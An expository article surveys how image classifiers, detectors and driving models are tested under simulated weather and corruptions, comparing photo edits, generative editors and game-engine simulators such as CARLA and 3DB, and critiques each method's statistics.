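ImageNet-C applies the same amount of blur or fog at every distance. Kar and colleagues designed 3D Common Corruptions to take the shape of the scene into account. Its 20 corruptions include fog that thickens with distance, computed with the fog equation.

To change the focus of a photograph, the program divides the scene into layers by depth and picks one to keep sharp. It blurs each of the other layers by an amount based on its distance from the sharp one, then recombines them. The result can show a sharp car in front of a blurred street, or the reverse, whereas ImageNet-C would blur both.

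To add motion blur, the program uses the depth map to turn the photograph into a 3D cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera along a short path, renders the view from several positions, and combines the views. If the camera moves sideways by s metres, a point d metres away shifts in the image by f s/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a movement of 5 centimetres, an object at 2 metres shifts by 25 pixels, one at 10 metres by 5 pixels, and one at 50 metres by 1 pixel. Moving the camera also exposes background that the photograph did not record, so another program has to fill the gaps with invented detail.

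Kar and colleagues change the light by loading a mesh of the whole scene into Blender, a 3D graphics program, and placing new lamps in it. They can add a flash at the camera, a lamp outside the frame that casts shadows into the picture, or several lamps of different brightness.

A mesh also lets testers move the camera until one object partly hides another. In one test, a segmentation model recognised a fridge about equally well until half of it was hidden, but its results for a couch grew steadily worse as more of it was hidden.

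Few photo collections come with meshes, so the suite's own images show the insides of scanned buildings. Kar and colleagues applied 14 of the corruptions, at five severities each, to 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a collection of such scans, producing about a million images.

The severity levels were made comparable with those of ImageNet-C using structural similarity (SSIM). For each corruption that exists in both suites, such as motion blur, the five levels were adjusted until the average SSIM between altered and clean images was the same in both. The other corruptions were kept to a similar SSIM range.

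Fog images matched by SSIM are similar only on average. Distance-dependent fog leaves the foreground nearly clear and hides the background, while ImageNet-C's fog affects both, so different objects can be hidden in two images with the same SSIM.

For photographs without depth maps, Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single image. They tested the estimates on Replica, a collection of scanned rooms with known depth, by making 1,280 altered images with the true depth and the same set again with the estimated depth. They then ran a model that predicts which way each surface faces. Its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

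The square of 0.79 is 0.62, so the errors with estimated depth account for about three fifths of the variation in the errors with true depth. Estimated depth is probably good enough for comparing average scores, but less reliable for judging a single image. The result may not hold for streets, where objects are much further away than in a room.

Geometry affects what a model can learn from altered images. Kar and colleagues took a model that predicts surface directions and trained it further on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Its error fell by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D ones. After they added 3D corruptions to the training, its error on the 3D ones was 12% below its starting value. The extra training did not improve the model on a separate collection of ordinary photographs, where its average error was 24.4 degrees at the start and 24.7 degrees at the end.

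Methods can also rank differently on the two suites. ANT, a method for training robust classifiers, had a better mCE than AugMix, another such method, on ImageNet-C, but the two performed similarly on a 3D version of the same photographs.

### Weather from generative models

A generative image model learns from a very large number of pictures to produce new ones. Given a photograph and an instruction such as "make it rain heavily", it returns an edited version. It can put reflections on a wet road, lay snow on roofs and switch on headlights, none of which the formulas above can do. It doesn't need data on depth, shapes or materials, because it has learned what such scenes usually look like. But it redraws the whole picture, so it can also change things that should stay the same, such as the cyclist.

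In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared four such editors with imgaug and albumentations, two widely used libraries of rule-based image changes. They used each method to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs from the Swiss collection. Three AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged the results. Each compared the edited picture with the original and accepted the edit only if the weather looked convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

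The best editor, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, had an average acceptance rate of 94.8%, while the better of the two libraries reached 26.3%. The jury also judged real bad-weather photographs:

| Condition | Real photographs | Qwen edits | Better rule-based library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | 19% or less |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | 19% or less |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 15.8% |

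The rule-based libraries did best in fog, probably because much of fog's effect is a loss of contrast. At night they came close to one of the editors, Flux Kontext, but only because it also did badly. It reached just 17.6%, apparently because it made the pictures too dark.

The two kinds of method failed for different reasons. When jurors rejected a picture from imgaug, they objected only to unrealistic weather 97.5% of the time. When they rejected one from OpenAI's editor, GPT-Image-1, they objected only to changes in the scene 74% of the time. Since jurors rejected about 14% of GPT-Image-1's pictures, in roughly one judgement in ten they found the weather convincing but the scene altered. This fault is more dangerous for a test suite, because the picture looks right but its label may be wrong.

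These acceptance rates are better for ranking methods than for judging how realistic any of them is. Google's model accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two jurors accepted more than 70% of the edits. Google's model may have detected faults that the others missed. The jurors also judged the real photographs only on the weather, without seeing a clear version. An editing method can raise its acceptance rate by exaggerating the weather, since light rain in a real photograph may be hard to see. Ruck and colleagues did not check the jury against human judges.

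As a second test, they converted every picture into an embedding and measured its distance from the embeddings of real photographs in the same weather. By one such measure, held-out real photographs scored 0.2 to 3.2, edits by GPT-Image-1 averaged 46.5, and edits by imgaug averaged 201.5. Some of the gap is unrelated to the weather, because the edited pictures started as different scenes. GPT-Image-1 also did better than Qwen on this measure, whereas the jury had ranked Qwen higher.

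Neither test covers severity. An instruction to add heavy rain doesn't specify a rainfall rate, so the amount of rain may differ between editors, or between photographs altered by the same editor.

### Generated weather in video

Training a video-editing model on real examples would require footage of the same traffic in sun and in snow, which nobody can film. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 7,000 videos of real bad weather, used existing software to make an artificial clear version of each, and trained a video model to turn the clear versions back into the real ones.

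The model therefore learned how weather looks from real footage, but its training input was artificial. When given real clear videos, it could mistake sun glare for weather and produce unnatural rain or snow. To correct this, Ning and colleagues also trained it to remove weather, used it to make more realistic clear versions of the footage, and trained it again on those. The finished model can add tyre spray, moving windscreen wipers, reflections on wet roads and settled snow.

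The editing model could still invent objects or deform cars. To discourage this, the researchers ran SAM3, a segmentation model, on the videos before and after editing, and measured how well the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the two versions overlapped. Using this overlap as a reward in further training raised the average intersection over union (IoU) from 0.54 to 0.69.

An IoU of 0.69 leaves much of the labelled area in doubt, but the editor may not have moved or erased anything, because SAM3 may miss a car behind thick snow. For this reason, Ning and colleagues call the comparison between clear and bad-weather videos unreliable, and they computed the reward while the model was leaving the weather mostly unchanged. SAM3 also supplied the reward, which weakens the check further, because the model may have learned to make videos that score well with SAM3 in particular. Discarding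 every video with a low overlap wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would tend to remove the worst weather, which the tester most wants to include.

Preserving a scene can also conflict with adding convincing weather. Among the methods that Ning and colleagues compared, the general video editor Wan2.1-VACE changed the structure of the scenes least but had the lowest realism score. An editor that left every video unchanged would keep all the labels correct, but its videos couldn't be used to test how a model handles added weather.

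### Driving models under nine corruptions

Simple image-space corruptions remain in wide use. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models for driving on nine of them. These models take camera images and a command such as "turn left" and output a path for the car. The test scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark of 12,146 recorded traffic situations. NAVSIM scores each planned four-second path from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safety margin, and a collision or a departure from the road can reduce the score to zero.

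Fu and colleagues corrupted the camera images before any model processed them, so all models received the same input. They then checked whether the order of 11 models on clean images stayed the same under each corruption. Their measure, Kendall's τ, counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Eleven models form 55 pairs. Snow reversed 17 of them and left 38 as they were, so τ = (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38.

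| Corruption | τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
| Darkening | 0.82 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |

Some reversals involve models that were almost tied, but others are large. ReCogDrive-2B beat OneVL 90.7 to 88.9 on clean images but lost 84.9 to 86.1 in snow. Nine of the 17 pairs that reversed in snow include AutoVLA, which fell from 89.5 to 56.9, or WAM-Flow, which fell from 90.4 to 78.3.

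Snow also lowered every model's score more than noise did, so the low agreement may result partly from the strength of the snow. A milder version might have changed the order of the models less.

One version of the model NoRD scored 76.6 on clean images and 76.8 in rain, but a stable score isn't always a sign of robustness. Fu and colleagues replaced all the camera images with plain grey to see how much each model depended on them, and concluded that a model can appear robust because it largely ignores its cameras. Besides images, NAVSIM gives models the car's speed and a navigation command, so a model can plan a plausible path on an easy road with little help from the images.

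Training on corrupted images helped mainly against similar corruptions. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and darkened images, which reduced the average number of points it lost under those two conditions from 2.20 to 0.38. Across three other corruptions that were not in its training, nearly all the improvement was in motion blur, which is similar to ordinary blur. After a further stage of training, the planner scored 86.0 in snow, compared with 85.7 for a version first trained only on clean images.

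### Video questions in artificial and real weather

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. An easy question might be whether the car stopped for a red light, and a harder one might be how many vehicles were waiting on the left at the start. The suite has 10,841 altered videos with three questions each. The driving videos have artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness, and the videos of daily life have other faults, such as blur and transmission errors.

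The weather programs have no reconstructed geometry and rely on rough assumptions about the scene. They draw rain and snow as several layers of particles that follow smooth paths from frame to frame, and they add haze and change the light. The rain program adds approximate reflections to the road, but the snow never settles. The night program darkens the scene and adds approximate headlights, street lighting, glare and noise. The programs apply rain, snow and darkness to brightness values proportional to light, which avoids the error of applying them after the tone curve. The fog is a drifting pattern of varying thickness combined with a loss of contrast, so it is closer to a moving version of ImageNet-C's fog than to the fog equation.

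All 23 models scored 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points lower on the altered videos than on the clean originals when answering the same questions. Each corruption has only one strength, so the suite can't measure how strong a corruption must be before a model begins to fail.

He and colleagues also collected 572 real driving videos, mostly from rain, snow, fog and night, and wrote new questions for them. Google's Gemma 4 beat Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, a model of about the same size, by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four artificial conditions, but lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the four real ones. He and colleagues point out that the real videos showed different places and had different questions, so the weather may not be the only reason for the reversal.

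The overall ranking of models was more stable. Across the 23 models, total scores on altered and real videos have a rank correlation of about 0.85, although the altered total includes the videos of daily life. Some of this agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes, since larger models generally did better on both sets. The correlation is much weaker evidence about which of two similar models will do better in real rain.

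Training on altered videos also improved scores on real ones. After one pass through about 31,000 questions on altered videos, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 76.7% to 81.1% on the real videos. More training could undo the gain. At a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, extending training from half a pass to two raised the score on new altered videos from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered the score on real ones from 77.8% to 75.0%.

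## Test suites built inside 3D simulators

In a simulator, a tester can change the viewpoint and the objects in a scene, whereas an altered photograph keeps those of the original. But someone first has to build every object and street in the simulator.

### Building a suite with 3DB

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, present software that tests a model on 3D objects in many poses and surroundings. The work has five steps:

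1. Collect meshes of objects that the model should recognise, and environments to put them in.
2. Choose what to vary, such as the object's rotation or the camera's distance. In 3DB, each such setting is a control.
3. Choose a search policy, which is the rule for picking the combinations of settings to render.
4. Load the model.
5. Run the model on the rendered images and look for patterns in its mistakes.

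Rendered controls in 3DB change the scene before the renderer draws it. One changes the simulated sky to match the time of day, which also changes the light on the object. Post-processing controls change the finished image. 3DB includes the ImageNet-C corruptions as a post-processing control, so an image can combine a 3D mug and table with fog that doesn't thicken with distance. Testers need to know which kind of control produced a result in order to interpret it.

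3DB normally renders with Blender, which took about 15 seconds per image in scenes with complex backgrounds. Leclerc and colleagues still produced about 100 images a second by spreading the work over many processor cores. Testers can swap Blender for a more accurate research renderer or a faster, less realistic one.

For ground truth, 3DB can save a label for every pixel, a depth map, and a map of which part of the object's surface each pixel shows. The suite in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), built in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, saves a black-and-white mask of the object with every image.

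A mask can include a pedestrian hidden by fog, just as a label copied from a clear photograph can. In a simulator, the tester can calculate the transmission from the pedestrian's distance and the fog's density, and leave out pedestrians whose transmission is below a chosen limit, but the right limit depends on the camera.

Small technical faults can also look like failures of the model. Leinberger's program waits for detailed textures to load before it captures an image, because an engine may show blurry versions first. It restores the original light and materials between stages so changes don't build up from one image to the next. It also keeps each object within 60% of the frame's width and height, since a model might otherwise do worse on some objects only because they look smaller.

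### How simulators produce fog

Testers control the weather in a simulator with a few numbers. Project AirSim, the successor to the drone simulator AirSim, has effects for rain, snow, leaves, dust and fog, each with a density from 0 to 1, according to iamaisim's *API Overview*. Falling and settled snow are separate effects, so a tester can render a snowstorm over a bare road. CARLA's *AWeather Class Reference* lists 14 weather settings for the driving simulator, including cloudiness, rain, wetness, wind and the height of the sun, but none for snow.

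CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which approximates most of the physics because it has to draw many images a second. CARLA's developers explain many of these approximations in their comments in *Weather.cpp*, the weather code of a 2026 development version.

CARLA uses Unreal's exponential height fog, which is thickest near the ground. Let β be the fog's attenuation coefficient at the height of the camera, and suppose that the fog thins by a factor of e, about 2.7, every H metres upwards. For an object at distance d and at height h above the camera, the transmission is

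t = exp(−β d × (H/h) × (1 − exp(−h/H)))

For objects level with the camera, this reduces to exp(−βd), the transmission in uniform fog. With β = 0.03 per metre and H = 20 metres, a cyclist 50 metres away has a transmission of 0.22. A window at the same distance but 20 metres higher has 0.39, so it is easier to see.

The engine then blends the object's light with the fog's colour, as in the fog equation. It does this before cutting off the picture's brightness at white, so a headlight stays white instead of turning grey as it would in an altered photograph. The equation's other faults remain, so distant edges are too sharp and lamps have no halo.

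Unreal also offers volumetric fog, which divides the space in front of the camera into cells and computes the light scattered in each one. This can show the beam of a headlight, but it takes more computing time, and the cells are too coarse for fine detail.

Some fog settings have no physical counterpart. monoDrive, another driving simulator built on Unreal, has a setting for the fog's maximum opacity. If a tester sets it to 0.9, at least a tenth of an object's light gets through at any distance. In the example fog, the true transmission at 200 metres is 0.0025, so about forty times too much light from a lorry at that distance would reach the camera.

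### Rain, wet roads and cloudy skies

CARLA draws falling rain as particles in a box around each camera. The box extends 40 metres ahead, 10 metres behind and 20 metres to each side. The code sets the drops' speed to 10 metres per second, close to that of a large real raindrop, but gives all the streaks the same brightness and opacity settings.

There are no drops beyond 40 metres, so the fog setting has to produce the haze of distant rain. The developers note that the default fog scale makes this haze too thin for heavy rain. Each camera also has its own box of drops, so two cameras side by side on a car record different rain. This could cause errors in a system that measures distance by comparing their images.

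Raindrops on the lens and the dirt that CARLA adds in a dust storm are screen-space effects, which means the engine computes them from the rendered picture instead of from objects in the scene. Both are therefore image-space corruptions, even though they come from a game engine.

One weather setting may control several effects. In CARLA, the precipitation setting controls both the falling drops and the drops on the lens, so a lower score in "rain" could come from either. In a MathWorks simulator, drops on the lens have their own switch, but a single rain setting controls the falling rain, wetness, puddles and ripples.

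An engine makes a road look wet by changing the road's material, usually making it darker and shinier, without simulating water flowing over the surface. A weather sample for the game engine Unity makes wind ripples in puddles by sliding two textures across each other. Some engines also take reflections from the rendered picture, so a wet road can't reflect a lamp above the frame. Engines can also show settled snow with a white material, but the shapes underneath stay the same, so the snow doesn't bury the kerbs.

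CARLA's developers adjusted parts of its sky by eye. The engine's thick clouds looked broken, dark and bluish because its light calculation loses most of the light that real clouds let through to the ground. The developers made the clouds glow to replace the missing light, and compared the result with footage of real overcast and rainy skies. They also made the moon about four times its real width because it looks better on screen.

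| Effect in CARLA | How the engine produces it | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Fog equation, thinning with height | Edges too sharp, no halos around lamps |
| Falling rain | Particles around each camera | No drops beyond 40 metres |
| Drops or dirt on the lens | Filter over the rendered picture | Screen-space effect |
| Wet road | Changes to the road's material | No flowing water |
| Overcast sky | Dimmer sun, glowing clouds | Brightness adjusted by eye |

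### Settings that do not do what they say

Most weather settings have no physical unit. In CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, cloudiness is a number from 0 to 100. HoloOcean, a simulator for underwater vehicles, sets rain by the number of particles, and the *Weather Controller* part of its manual gives 1,000 to 4,000 as typical of realistic rain. Neither number can be compared directly with a weather report.

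The same weather setting can also produce different weather in different versions of a simulator. An older version of CARLA divided the fog setting by 100 before passing it to the engine, while the 2026 code divides it by 1,000, so a setting of 50 used to give an engine density of 0.5 and now gives 0.05. The older version also treated metres as centimetres, so the fog started at the camera, and it removed the fog from everything more than a kilometre away.

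Another error left the wetness setting with almost no effect. One part of the program converted a wetness of 90 to 0.9, and another divided it by 100 again, leaving 0.009. A tester who varied the setting would have seen no change in a model's score and might have concluded that the model could handle wet roads. The 2026 code corrects these errors, which may not affect studies that used other versions.

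Testers can check the fog by placing a black-and-white board 50 metres from the virtual camera and comparing its contrast with and without fog, using brightness values from before the tone curve. If the contrast falls to 40% of its clear value, the extinction coefficient β is −ln(0.40)/50 = 0.018 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 160 metres.

Changes in the weather may also take time to appear. Unreal updates indirect light over many frames to save computation. In one CARLA town, the developers found that the streets still looked daylit for more than 20 seconds after a sudden change from day to night, and they reduced the delay to about 6 seconds. A program that changes the time and immediately takes a picture would record a night sky above a daylit street.

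### What 3DB found about one classifier

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to test ResNet-18, a small image classifier that correctly classified 69.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They collected 3D models for 16 ImageNet classes, including a mug, a lemon and a hammer, and rendered them in random positions, orientations and sizes.

Accuracy depended heavily on the background. Across 20 environments, average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. When the researchers then rendered the mug in 408 environments, the classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains behind the mug, and worst indoors and in cities, where people normally see mugs. Accuracy was lower when the background contained more edges, so clutter may have mattered more than whether mugs are usually found in that setting.

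The classifier usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed at that size against one sunlit mountain landscape. A test suite that varied only the size or only the background could miss this failure.

In another experiment, the researchers covered objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile. Among images that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%. Its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. Other researchers had found the same tendency using altered photographs, while this experiment used complete 3D objects.

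Leclerc and colleagues recorded which parts of a mug were visible in each image and found that the classifier was less accurate when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied partly on the coffee. To test this, they wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered each mixture from many viewpoints. This took one researcher less than a day.

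The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

Since nothing else in the scene changed, the liquid must have caused the changes in the answers. The exact percentage is harder to interpret. Testing more liquids makes it more likely that at least one will change the answer, and a change from "coffee mug" to "cup" counts as much as a change to "pill bottle". The classifier also had low confidence on this mug from the start, so a small change could alter its answer.

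### The effect of a particular 3D model

Before these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 13.4% for the mug to 100% for the baseball and the lemon. Results for eight of the objects are:

| Object | Simple renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
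| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |

The renders were easier than the photographs for six of the eight objects, so being artificial did not in itself make them harder. The photographs show many different lemons, often among other things, while the renders show one lemon by itself. The classifier can therefore get every rendered lemon right if that lemon has a typical shape and colour, and can fail on almost every render of a mug if the one mug used has an unusual shape or a poor texture.

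An object's accuracy without fog limits how far its score can fall. Fog can lower the mug's accuracy by at most 13.4 points, but the lemon's by up to 100, so a small drop for the mug doesn't mean that the classifier recognises mugs well in fog. One remedy is to count only the images that the model classified correctly before the change, as Leclerc and colleagues did for the animal skins.

The eight simple-render scores average 69%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. As an estimate of the average score for similar objects, this figure has a standard error of 36/√8, or about 13 points. Adding more objects would reduce that error, but rendering a million more images of the same eight meshes would leave it almost unchanged.

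Leinberger used three meshes for each of 55 categories, which makes it easier to notice an unusual mesh. The suite scores answers on a broad measure and a strict one. For a chair, the broad measure accepts "office chair", "folding chair" and "barber chair", while the strict measure requires the exact class. This separates confusion between similar objects from a complete failure to recognise the chair.

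Models did much worse on Leinberger's renders than on natural photographs. ResNet-50, an older classifier trained on labelled images, declined particularly sharply. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, declined less but still did poorly on views from above. The overall drop combines the effects of artificial images and unfamiliar views, so it is better to compare different views of the same mesh.

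### A stop sign in 972 scenarios

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used CARLA to test five object detectors. In their basic test, a car travels towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They ran the detectors on the camera images and recorded each one's confidence score for the sign.

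The detectors have to find the sign while the car can still stop. For a speed of s kilometres per hour, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the researchers calculated the stopping distance in metres as

s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f)

The first term is the distance the car covers before braking, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) is about 26 metres. To pass, the five detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and stay at or above that level.

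This rule is strict because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 to pass. A car that used only the best of the five detectors might pass in scenes where the group failed.

The first set of experiments varied cloudiness, precipitation, fog density, and the direction and height of the sun, with three values for each of these five settings. The researchers combined these with four scenes in which the sign was clear, slightly hidden, partly hidden or hard to distinguish from a vehicle behind it. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added obstacles such as trees and bushes, as well as graffiti and other changes to the sign.

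The detectors passed easily in clear weather when nothing blocked the sign. Of the five weather settings, fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect. Performance was worst in thick fog and low light, and detection was harder at greater distances. Hiding part of the sign delayed detection in both good and bad weather.

The ranking of conditions depends on the values the researchers chose. The sun ranged from high in the sky to 10 degrees below the horizon, and the fog setting ranged from 0 to 67%. The design did not match these changes in strength to the changes in rain or cloud, so a narrower range for the sun or a wider one for the rain might have changed the order.

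Vassilev and colleagues also treated disagreement between the detectors as a warning. If the detectors' confidences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.43. If fog then makes all five miss the sign, the standard deviation falls to zero even though detection has got worse. The researchers recognise this problem and interpret the disagreement together with the average confidence.

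Four of the runs they describe had the same parked ambulance partly hiding the sign:

| Conditions | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 metres |
| Rain at night | about 12.5 metres |
| Rain by day | 11 to 12 metres |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11 to 12 metres |

All four runs failed by a wide margin, but the bad weather delayed detection by only one to three metres compared with the clear day. The ambulance probably caused most of the delay. The researchers picked these runs as examples, so the small differences may not be typical of the other scenarios.

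The rain tests were also too lenient about stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, but they kept the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres in all the simulated tests. A detector could therefore pass in heavy rain and still find the sign too late for the car to stop.

In one of the more extreme runs, the researchers describe strong glare from a sun directly ahead but list the sun's elevation as 10 degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere. Either the number is wrong or the simulator rendered light that the real sun could not have produced.

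The researchers also made two runs with a physical car, while a person partly hid a real stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, the average confidence rose above 0.75 early, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was ten metres from the sign, and recovered just before the 6-metre stopping distance. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car had passed its 19-metre stopping distance. Late and unstable detection can therefore happen outside the simulator. The runs do not test the ranking of fog, sun and rain, because the researchers report no bad weather in either run.

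Vassilev and colleagues list other limits. They tested only one type of object, CARLA simplifies weather, and its images show much less motion blur than those from a real camera moving at speed.

### Choosing which scenes to render

A grid, which tests every combination of the chosen values, quickly becomes too large. If Vassilev and colleagues had used ten values for each weather setting instead of three, the first set would have grown from 972 scenarios to 400,000. Using three values for all 14 of CARLA's weather settings would produce 4.8 million scenarios, even with a single street and no obstacles. The researchers say this growth kept them from testing more settings or finer steps.

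Grids also include unrealistic combinations. In the first set, 216 of the 324 scenarios without clouds had rain. Rain without clouds can help separate the effect of falling drops from that of a dark sky, but it is of little use for testing how models perform in ordinary rain.

With five settings of five values each, a full grid needs 3,125 images per object, while changing one setting at a time from a standard scene needs only 21. The smaller set works well if the effects of the settings add up, but it would miss failures like that of the enlarged orange, which appeared only against a particular background.

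Random sampling picks a new value for every setting in each scene. A random set of 972 scenes can cover 972 different fog densities, while the grid covered only three. The precision of the average doesn't depend on the number of settings. If a model fails in 10% of the possible scenes, 972 random ones estimate that share with a standard error of about one percentage point. Rare failures are harder to catch. If a model fails in only 0.1% of the possible scenes, a random set of 972 has a 38% chance of including none of them.

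A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next scenes. If a detector barely finds a cyclist at a fog setting of 60, the program might next try 65, or the same fog with a lower sun. This often finds failures with fewer images, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to their grid. But a search can spend most of its time around the first failure it finds and miss a different one.

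The share of failures in a guided search doesn't estimate how common failures are. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of all possible scenes. A random sample of 1,000 scenes would contain about 10 failures. A guided search might instead test 100 random scenes, find one failure, and pick its other 900 scenes from the same failing region. It would then record 901 failures in 1,000 scenes for the same detector. To correct for this, the tester has to know how likely the search was to choose each scene.

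Even the 1% from random sampling depends on the limits of the settings. Suppose a detector fails whenever the fog setting is above 90. If the tester samples evenly from 0 to 100, the detector fails in 10% of the scenes. If the upper limit is 95, it fails in about 5%, and if the limit is 90, it never fails.

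## Experiments that compare rendered weather with image edits

Building a 3D street takes far more work than adding fog to a photograph, so it matters whether the two methods give different test results. The direct way to find out is to render one clear scene, add fog to it by each method, and score the same models on every version. None of the studies below does all of this. The closest ones compare two methods on blur instead of weather, or render the weather but don't score models on an edited version of the same scenes.

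### Refocused images

Kar and colleagues tested whether the effects in 3D Common Corruptions match those of Adobe After Effects, an expensive commercial program for film and video effects. They used After Effects as a stand-in for reality because labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce. Their source images came from Hypersim, a collection of computer-generated rooms with exact depth maps. They made 200 images focused on the near or far part of the room, once with their own program and once with After Effects. They then ran one model, which predicts the direction each surface faces, on both versions and compared its errors.

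Errors under the depth-aware blur had a correlation of 0.80 with errors under After Effects. The ImageNet-C blur, which ignores depth, and random noise both gave errors that matched After Effects less closely. The noise was a control, because a cluttered room may be hard for the model however the image is altered, and that alone makes errors correlate. The depth-aware blur matched After Effects better than this shared difficulty can explain.

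Since the rooms and the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that a depth-aware blur that needs little computation can replace one that needs much more. It is only indirect evidence about weather, because defocus spreads each point of light over a patch, while fog removes some of the light and adds airlight. The After Effects blur also differs from that of a real lens. A real lens collects some light from just behind the edge of a blurred object close to it, where the background is missing from a finished image. Any program that starts from the finished image has to estimate that background. If two programs estimate it in similar ways, their results will match each other better than they match a real photograph.

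Kar and colleagues also scored seven models on the 2D corruptions, the 3D corruptions and the After Effects images. All seven ranked in the same order on the 2D and 3D corruptions, and only the top two changed places on the After Effects images. This agreement was easy to get because the worst model's error on the 2D corruptions was nearly three times the best one's. The two models that changed places had errors of 5.32 and 5.29 on the 2D corruptions, so the ranking was least reliable for models with similar errors.

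In another experiment, Kar and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the model's prediction for each image, and correlated these changes between pairs of corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.32 between two 2D corruptions, 0.28 between two 3D corruptions, and 0.30 between a 2D and a 3D one. They take the low correlations as a sign that their 3D corruptions are diverse and overlap little with the older 2D ones.

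However, the average correlation between depth-aware (3D) and 2D corruptions lies between the averages within each set. It should be clearly lower than both if 3D corruptions as a group tested something that 2D corruptions miss. On average, a 3D corruption differs from a 2D one about as much as two 2D corruptions differ from each other. These averages also include pairs as unlike as noise and blur, so they are little help in judging whether flat fog can replace fog that thickens with distance.

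### Weather added after rendering

A dataset built with a game engine can still have weather that was added by editing the images. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) has more than two million images of traffic signs, some from videos of Belgian streets and some from a city built in Unreal Engine 4. The "UR" in its name stands for "Unreal and Real". The researchers used After Effects to add rain, snow, haze and other conditions to both kinds of video, so all of the weather in the dataset is an image-space corruption.

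*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes the full videos, 49 real and 49 rendered. The researchers chose Unreal partly because it gave them control over weather and lighting, but they still added the weather to the videos afterwards, which let them treat the real and rendered streets alike.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) gives the settings for the effects added to the real videos. Rain is a bluish tint with 10,000 to 100,000 drops. Haze is a flat grey layer over a pale, soft-edged ellipse, which someone moved by hand to follow the farthest point of the road. The ellipse makes the distance paler than the foreground without a depth map, but a nearby lorry in front of that point would receive the same haze as the horizon.

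CURE-TSR applies the same weather edits to real and rendered streets, whereas a comparison of weather methods needs different methods applied to the same street. The dataset could be used to test whether an edit lowers accuracy equally on real and rendered signs, but the 2017 experiments tested only real ones. Temel and colleagues added the rendered signs to the training data, which raised accuracy on real signs in 72 of 84 combinations of recognition method and condition. The average gain per method ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

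Accuracy in haze rose by 2.2 points on average, although none of the added images had haze. The researchers suggest that haze resembles the blur and overexposure in those images. Extra variety among the signs may also have helped. When they instead added edited copies of real signs already in the training set, average accuracy fell by 0.45%.

Researchers still use these filters as a substitute for weather. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes CURE-TSR's snow and rain as "realistic natural corruptions" and compares ways of training a classifier to withstand them. At the highest rain severity, a classifier trained only on clean signs scored 57.9%. One trained with AugMix, which uses mixtures of simple image changes, scored 29.7%, and the best method in the study reached 70.2%. These results show which training methods work on a particular After Effects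 filter, but not whether the same order would hold in real rain.

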